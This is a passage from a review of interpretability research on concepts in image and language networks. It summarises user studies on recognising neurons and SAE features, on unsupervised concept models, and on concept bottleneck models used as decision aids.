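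The match with people was weaker. Guo and colleagues correlated the similarities between all pairs of concepts in the network with those in two models of human meaning. The correlations were 0.14 and 0.29 when they averaged over 30 trained networks. They also compared the network with brain scans of 26 people looking at pictures of 95 objects. In the part of the visual cortex that responds to objects, the correlation was about 0.04 after they removed what the network's ordinary image features could explain.

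The correlation is statistically significant (p < 0.001) because it was consistently above zero across the 30 networks, but it is very small. Brain scans are noisy, which lowers any correlation, but this one still gives little reason to think that a separate concept layer makes a network organise its concepts as a brain does. The layer's 20 numbers also have no names, so it doesn't represent concepts explicitly, as a bottleneck model does.

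### From similar relations to easier inspection

Networks agree with people most closely about ordinary categories, such as dogs, fruit or furniture. Image networks often fail at broader groupings, such as recognising that lizards and dogs belong together, though training on human judgements largely corrects this. Language models handle broad categories well but are less reliable about colour, texture and which members of a category are typical. SAE features usually support only one step from general to specific, and even there the strengths of the features can be misleading.

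None of these studies shows that closer agreement makes a model easier to inspect. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe their method as a step towards more interpretable systems, but they measured agreement, accuracy and robustness. The experts who worked with Boggust and colleagues never compared a model that had human-like relations with one that didn't.

Two networks can also relate their concepts identically while storing them in different directions. In the example with two units, swapping the two numbers in every activation changes the lizard to (2, 1), the dog to (0, 2) and the fern to (2, 0). All three similarities and the odd one out stay the same, but the first unit now represents texture instead of animals. Someone inspecting either network would still have to find out which direction represents which concept.

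Human-like relations might also help by making a network's mistakes easier to anticipate. A person would expect a network to confuse a lizard with a newt, but not with a fern. Researchers could test this by showing people some answers from a network before and after retraining, then asking them to predict its mistakes on new pictures.

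## Can people understand and use the concepts?

To find out whether people would find one network easier to inspect than another, researchers have to give people something to do with the networks' concepts. They have used three kinds of task:

- **Recognition.** People see examples of what activates a concept, then name it or pick out another example.
- **Prediction.** People use the concepts to work out what the model will answer.
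- **Decision.** People do the model's task themselves with the concepts to help them, and may correct the model where they think it is wrong.

Someone can do well at one of these and badly at another. In the gull example, a birdwatcher may recognise the "red breast" concept but fail to predict the model's answer because they don't know that the model subtracts 3 for it. Someone who knows the whole formula can always predict the answer from the concept scores, but if they trust the model in evening light, they will make the same mistake it does and reject a real gull.

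### Single neurons and directions

*Local vs distributed representations* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can more easily recognise what activates a single neuron or what activates a direction across many neurons. It calls the neurons "local" and the directions "distributed", but both came from ResNet50, an image network with no named concepts built in. The study therefore compares two ways of reading the same network and doesn't test whether an explicit representation would be easier to read than a distributed one.

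The experimenters took 80 neurons from throughout the network and collected the 300 images that activated each one most. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates each image's activation by adding up a few recurring patterns in amounts of zero or more. Like a sparse autoencoder (SAE), this produces a dictionary of directions. From each dictionary, they picked the direction that was most often the strongest. If a neuron responded to both cats and cars, the chosen direction might respond only to cats.

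Participants saw nine images that strongly activated the neuron or direction and nine that hardly activated it. They then chose which of two new images belonged with the strongly activating ones, so guessing would be right half the time. Each person saw either only neurons or only directions. Of the 560 people who took part, 393 passed the practice and attention checks:

| Experiment | Neurons | Directions |
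|---|---|---|
| Basic task (138 people) | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| Both sets of images from similar categories (133 people) | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| Computer-generated images added (122 people) | 74.1% | 80.0% |

The experiment with similar categories was meant to stop participants from picking the right image without working out what the neuron responds to. For example, if the weakly activating images all show monkeys, a participant can simply choose the new image without a monkey. The experimenters couldn't always find suitable images, so they only partly prevented this.

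Directions had a significant advantage over neurons in all three experiments, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. Switching off a direction also generally lowered the score of the network's answer more than switching off a neuron did, except in the earliest group of layers.

The advantage is useful but modest, at 5 to 9 percentage points, since people were already right about three-quarters of the time with neurons. Colin and colleagues call their task a "loose proxy" for interpretability, because people can group similar images without being able to say what they have in common. They also tested only the most prominent direction for each neuron, and the rest of a dictionary may be harder to understand. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* also reports an advantage over neurons, in a user study of AlexNet, an older network, that used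 principal components instead of a sparse dictionary.

### Do better networks have clearer features?

The same group later showed how much the two-image task depends on shortcuts. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the neuron. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. An earlier study had scored ResNet-50 higher, at 83% against 80% for ViT-B/32. After subtracting these new baselines, ViT-B/32 scores higher, at about 26 points against 23 for ResNet-50.

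The shortcut must also have affected the comparison of neurons with directions. But it probably doesn't explain the directions' advantage, which was, if anything, larger when the experimenters made the shortcut harder to use.

For their main study, the researchers replaced the choice between two images with two other tasks. They trained SAEs on six vision transformers. For each feature, they showed people the nine images that activated it most strongly, with heatmaps of where it was active, and a synthetic image. In one task, people clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image. In the other, they described the feature in their own words.

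A click scores 0.5 if it lands where the feature's activity equals its average over the image. Suppose that a feature is active in one small area, so that its average activity is higher than the activity at 80% of the pixels. A click on a spot that beats 95% of the pixels then scores

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.875

Colin and colleagues describe 0.5 as the chance level, but random clicks on this feature would average 0.35. Four-fifths of them would land where activity is below average and score 0.25 on average, while the rest would average 0.75. The scale is therefore stricter for features that are active only in small areas.

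The results below come from 377 people who passed the checks. The pointing scores are multiplied by 100. Agreement measures how similarly people described the same feature.

| Network | Trained on | Pointing | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Category labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Category labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Images and captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
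| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Images and captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

CLIP, SigLIP and the two DINO networks are *foundation models*, which developers train on broad collections of data and then adapt to many tasks. People found the features of all four harder to locate and describe than those of ViT-B, the network of the same size trained on category labels. The choice of features may partly explain this, because the experimenters selected those that mattered most for recognising ImageNet categories, which could favour networks trained on category labels.

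The researchers' conclusion that interpretability is largely unrelated to performance is too strong for a study of only six networks. The correlations between interpretability, as they measured it, and performance at classifying images or labelling the parts of a scene ranged from −0.48 to −0.77. None was significant, but a study this small could easily miss a real trade-off. It is safer to conclude that better-performing networks don't have clearer features.

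People were most confident about DINOv2, but they were worst at locating its features and agreed least about what those features were. Asking people whether they understand a feature is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they do.

The study also gives some evidence that human-like relations between concepts make features easier to understand. Networks that matched people better on the odd-one-out task with THINGS objects also had features that people could locate more easily (correlation 0.84). On another set of broad similarity judgements, the correlation was 0.71, which wasn't significant with six networks. Agreement about fine distinctions, such as which butterflies look most alike, didn't predict interpretability.

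The concentration of a feature's activity was an even better predictor, with a correlation of 0.91 for pointing despite the stricter scale. A feature confined to a beak gives people something definite to point at, unlike one spread over half the picture. Retraining a network on human similarity judgements and repeating the pointing task would show whether the relations alone make a difference.

### Concepts learned without labels

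A model can have explicit slots for concepts without anyone choosing the concepts in advance. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such model, the Learnable Concept-Based Model (LCBM). Its training favors slots that help both to classify a picture and to rebuild it, and encourages each slot to be active for only a limited share of pictures. People can then try to name each slot by looking at the pictures that activate it most.

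To find out how well this works, De Santis and colleagues asked 72 people 18 questions each. Half the questions were about LCBM and half were about BotCL, an earlier model that also learns its concepts without labels. There were three types of question:

- **Intruder.** Four of five pictures represent the same concept, and the participant has to find the one that doesn't.
- **Completion.** The participant sees four pictures of a concept and chooses another that belongs with them.
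- **Naming.** The participant names the concept in one or two words, or writes "no pattern".

LCBM did better on all three. It raised accuracy by up to 25% at finding the intruder and up to 64% at completing the set. The names people gave its concepts were also more alike, by up to 0.35 on a measure of similarity in meaning.

BotCL was a fairly weak baseline. On a dataset with 200 classes, its two versions classified 7% and 34% of pictures correctly, compared with 58% for LCBM. The study didn't include an ordinary network with an SAE or a bottleneck model with human labels, so it doesn't show whether people find LCBM's slots easier to recognise than the concepts from either of those.

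People can also find an intruder without identifying the concept. In one example, the intruder was both the only bird and the only animal with a black coat, so a participant could have chosen it for either reason. The naming question is harder to get right by accident, but two people can agree on a name that doesn't fit the concept's other cases.

The concepts in LCBM's slots overlap with existing human labels to a useful degree, but far from perfectly. The F1 score was 0.55 for bird attributes and 0.60 for broad groups of everyday objects, compared with 0.45 on both for a label-free bottleneck model.

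People can learn little about how LCBM will use a concept from its name, even if the name is accurate. A separate network sets the concept's weight for each picture, so "red breast" could count heavily against "gull" in one photograph and hardly at all in another. The developers show these weights next to each answer, but the participants didn't have to predict any answers. Participants in Guide Labs' study of its concept library didn't have to either.

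### Predicting what the model will answer

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked people to predict a model's output. They studied methods that explain an ordinary network's answer using concepts people have labelled in a set of photographs. One explanation for the answer "bedroom" adds 4.2 if there is a bed, subtracts 1.5 if there is a coffee table, and includes 35 more concepts.

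People given explanations of 8 concepts predicted the model's output correctly 64.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% for people who saw example pictures instead. Individual scores varied by 24 to 30 points around these averages, so Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the concepts offered little or no advantage.

People have to see which concepts are in a picture before they can use a weighted sum of them, and longer explanations made this harder. The 125 participants recognised an average of 71.7% of the concepts in each picture when the list had 8, but only 56.8% when it had 32. Most participants wanted explanations with no more than 32 concepts. Steerling-8B can use far more at a single position in a text, so its users would need some way to pick out the few that matter most.

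The explanations also depended on which photographs were used to produce them. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene-recognition network twice, using two photograph collections, ADE20k and Pascal. For a hockey arena, the explanation from ADE20k used concepts such as "grandstand", "goal" and "ice rink", while the one from Pascal used "plaything" and "road". "Dog" was part of the explanation for a cornfield only with Pascal, where dogs appear in 12% of photographs, compared with 0.5% in ADE20k.

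Other methods had the same problem. Network Dissection gave 60 of 123 neurons very different labels depending on the image collection, including one labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Concept activation vectors learned from the two collections for the same concept had an average similarity below 0.1, although each detected the concept well in its own collection. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues later found that probes rely on scenery, which may be one reason for the difference. If dogs usually appear indoors in one collection and on grass in the other, each vector may pick up a different background.

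Ramaswamy and colleagues also worried that a network may recognise a class without first recognising the concepts used to explain it, and later research on bottleneck models has borne this out. One explanation of "bathroom" used the concepts "toilet", "shower", "countertop", "bathtub" and "screen door", all of which were harder for a network to learn than "bathroom" itself. The network may therefore not need to recognise a bathtub to recognise a bathroom, much as Saralajew and colleagues' models seemed to infer a bird's attributes from its species. A person who reasons from the bathtub to the bathroom would be reasoning differently from the network, and would probably go wrong on unusual bathrooms.

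The evidence that features found without labels help people predict what a model will do is more indirect. The people who clicked on pictures and the 16 people in Chiaburu and colleagues' study of SAEs predicted where a feature would be active, but not what a model would answer. The four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts got better at choosing its moves, but that study had no comparison group.

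### Deciding with a model's help

In practice, many people want a model's concepts to help them reach the right answer, whatever the model says. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested this with 705 people. In one experiment, 363 of them judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 told two species of sparrow apart. The experimenters assigned people to one of four kinds of help, and everyone classified ten items:

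| Help from the model | Emails correct | Sparrows correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and its concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

The model used six concepts in each experiment, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for sparrows. Results from Ramaswamy and colleagues prompted the limit of six. People who could change a concept immediately saw whether the model's answer changed too.

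Both versions with concepts were significantly better than no help, but neither was significantly better than the model's answer alone. The model was right about eight of each person's ten items, so anyone who copied its answers would have scored 80%. People who used its concepts scored only two or three points more.

These averages combine cases where the model was right with cases where it was wrong. With emails, seeing the concepts seemed to help people avoid the model's mistakes. When the model was wrong, people who saw only its answer were right 55% of the time, compared with 68% for those who also saw concepts they couldn't change (p = 0.047).

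With sparrows, the benefit appeared when the model was right. People were correct 74% of the time without help, 85% with the model's answer, and about 90% with both its answer and its concepts. When the model was wrong, judging from the overall scores, people were right about 69% of the time without help and about 50% when they saw fixed concepts. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but it is a reason to worry that concepts can make a wrong answer more convincing.

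### Correcting the concepts

People were more likely to change a concept when the model had got it wrong. In the sparrow experiment, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. In the email experiment, they changed 22% and 9%. In both experiments, they therefore left most of the model's mistakes about concepts uncorrected.

When people changed at least one concept for a sparrow, they classified it correctly 88% of the time, compared with 79% when they changed none. With emails, changing concepts made no difference. One likely reason is that the email concepts were vaguer. When two of the researchers labelled the items themselves, they agreed on 90% of the labels for sparrows but only 74% for emails, where they had to judge, for example, whether a message had an "operational tone".

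About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raises that group's sparrow score from 83% to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the model's answer alone (p = 0.049). Excluding them also undoes the random assignment, though, because people who try out the concepts may also look more carefully at the birds. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this extra care explains the whole improvement, since the same exclusion didn't produce a comparable gain with emails. But care may matter more with unfamiliar birds than with familiar kinds of email.

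The experimenters also excluded 38% of the people in the sparrow experiment, mostly for failing attention checks, and most of those failures were in the group that had no help. They then filled the smaller groups instead of continuing to assign people at random. The results were the same for the first 400 people, whom they had assigned at random. If the people who remained in the group without help were unusually attentive, the experiment may understate how much the model helped.

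Conditions were otherwise favourable to the concepts. Bogani and colleagues chose photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checked the labels by hand. In the full bird collection, labels can refer to parts that a photograph doesn't show, so people would often have no visible evidence for a label.

The display also showed each concept only as present or absent, while the model used graded scores, so the same settings of the six boxes could lead to different answers. The instructions warned participants about this. Participants could still see what happened when they switched a concept on or off, but they couldn't have worked out the original answer from the boxes alone.

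Mistakes about concepts may also make people reject correct answers. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow experiment, people who could only look at the concepts seemed less willing to accept a correct answer when more of the concepts were wrong. People who could change the concepts didn't show this pattern. The difference between the two groups was barely significant (p = 0.042), and the decline in the first group wasn't significant by itself.

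Bogani and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Furby and colleagues (2025) in which people played blackjack with help from a bottleneck model. Changing the model's concepts seemed to improve their results, particularly when the model was less accurate, but each group had only 13 people. The participants also had to set yes-or-no concepts with a sliding scale, which may have confused them.

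### Comparing kinds of representation

The evidence is strongest that people can recognize the concepts, but it comes mainly from directions and features that researchers read out of ordinary networks. LCBM's explicit slots passed similar tests, but were compared with only one other method. Lists of human concepts fitted to an ordinary network helped people make predictions hardly more than example pictures did. The evidence on decisions comes from bottleneck models. People made clearly better decisions with these models than with no help, but did better than people given only an answer in just some conditions.

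Researchers gave people different tasks for distributed and explicit concepts, so the results reflect the tasks as much as the type of representation. They don't show that people recognise distributed concepts more easily and make better decisions with explicit ones. A fair test would give two groups the same sparrows and equally accurate models, one with six built-in concepts and the other with six features from an SAE.

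None of these experiments gave people explicit relations either. The sparrow model takes a weighted sum of its six concepts, and participants never saw a rule such as the one for Bart's citizenship. People may find such a rule easier to check than a weighted sum, or they may struggle to keep track of which object each part refers to.
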